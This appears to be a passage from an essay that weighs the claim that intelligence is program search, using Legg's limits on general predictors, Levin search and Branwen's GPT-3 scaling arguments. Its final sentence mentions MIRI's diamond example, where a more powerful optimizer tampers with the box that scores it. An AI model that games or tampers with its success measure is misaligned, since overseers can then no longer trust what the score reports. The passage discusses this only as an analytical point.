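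Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, which fits Branwen's emphasis on trial and error. But the theorem rules out only proofs about all sequences up to a given complexity. Mathematicians can still prove useful results about narrower classes, as Legg does for the short predictor.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who argue over whether intelligence is program search often argue about different claims. One is that we can describe intelligence as a search over programs. Another is that intelligence works by carrying out such a search. A third is that more computing power is enough to produce intelligence.

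A process can be described as a search even if no search takes place. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can be described as having picked, from all possible programs, one that prints the right answer, even though they didn't try any others. To show that a mind searches, we would need evidence that it produces alternatives and keeps some because they do better. Biologists have such evidence for evolution. Branwen's arguments about brains and extracted networks don't provide it for minds, because they are equally consistent with a general learning rule.

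A system that searches through programs can gain little from more computing power. A computer a million times faster lets Levin search handle programs only 20 bits longer. By contrast, Shannon's chess method, which searches through moves rather than programs, would play perfectly with enough computing power.

Branwen's evidence from GPT-3 bears most directly on the claim about computing power. But by Branwen's own account, the recipe also included a lot of data and a large network, and people had chosen the training method and the score. The evidence supports the view that more computation helps greatly when those other things are in place. Where the score is missing or easy to tamper with, more computation may not help at all. In MIRI's diamond example, a stronger computer would only be more likely to find a way to open the box.
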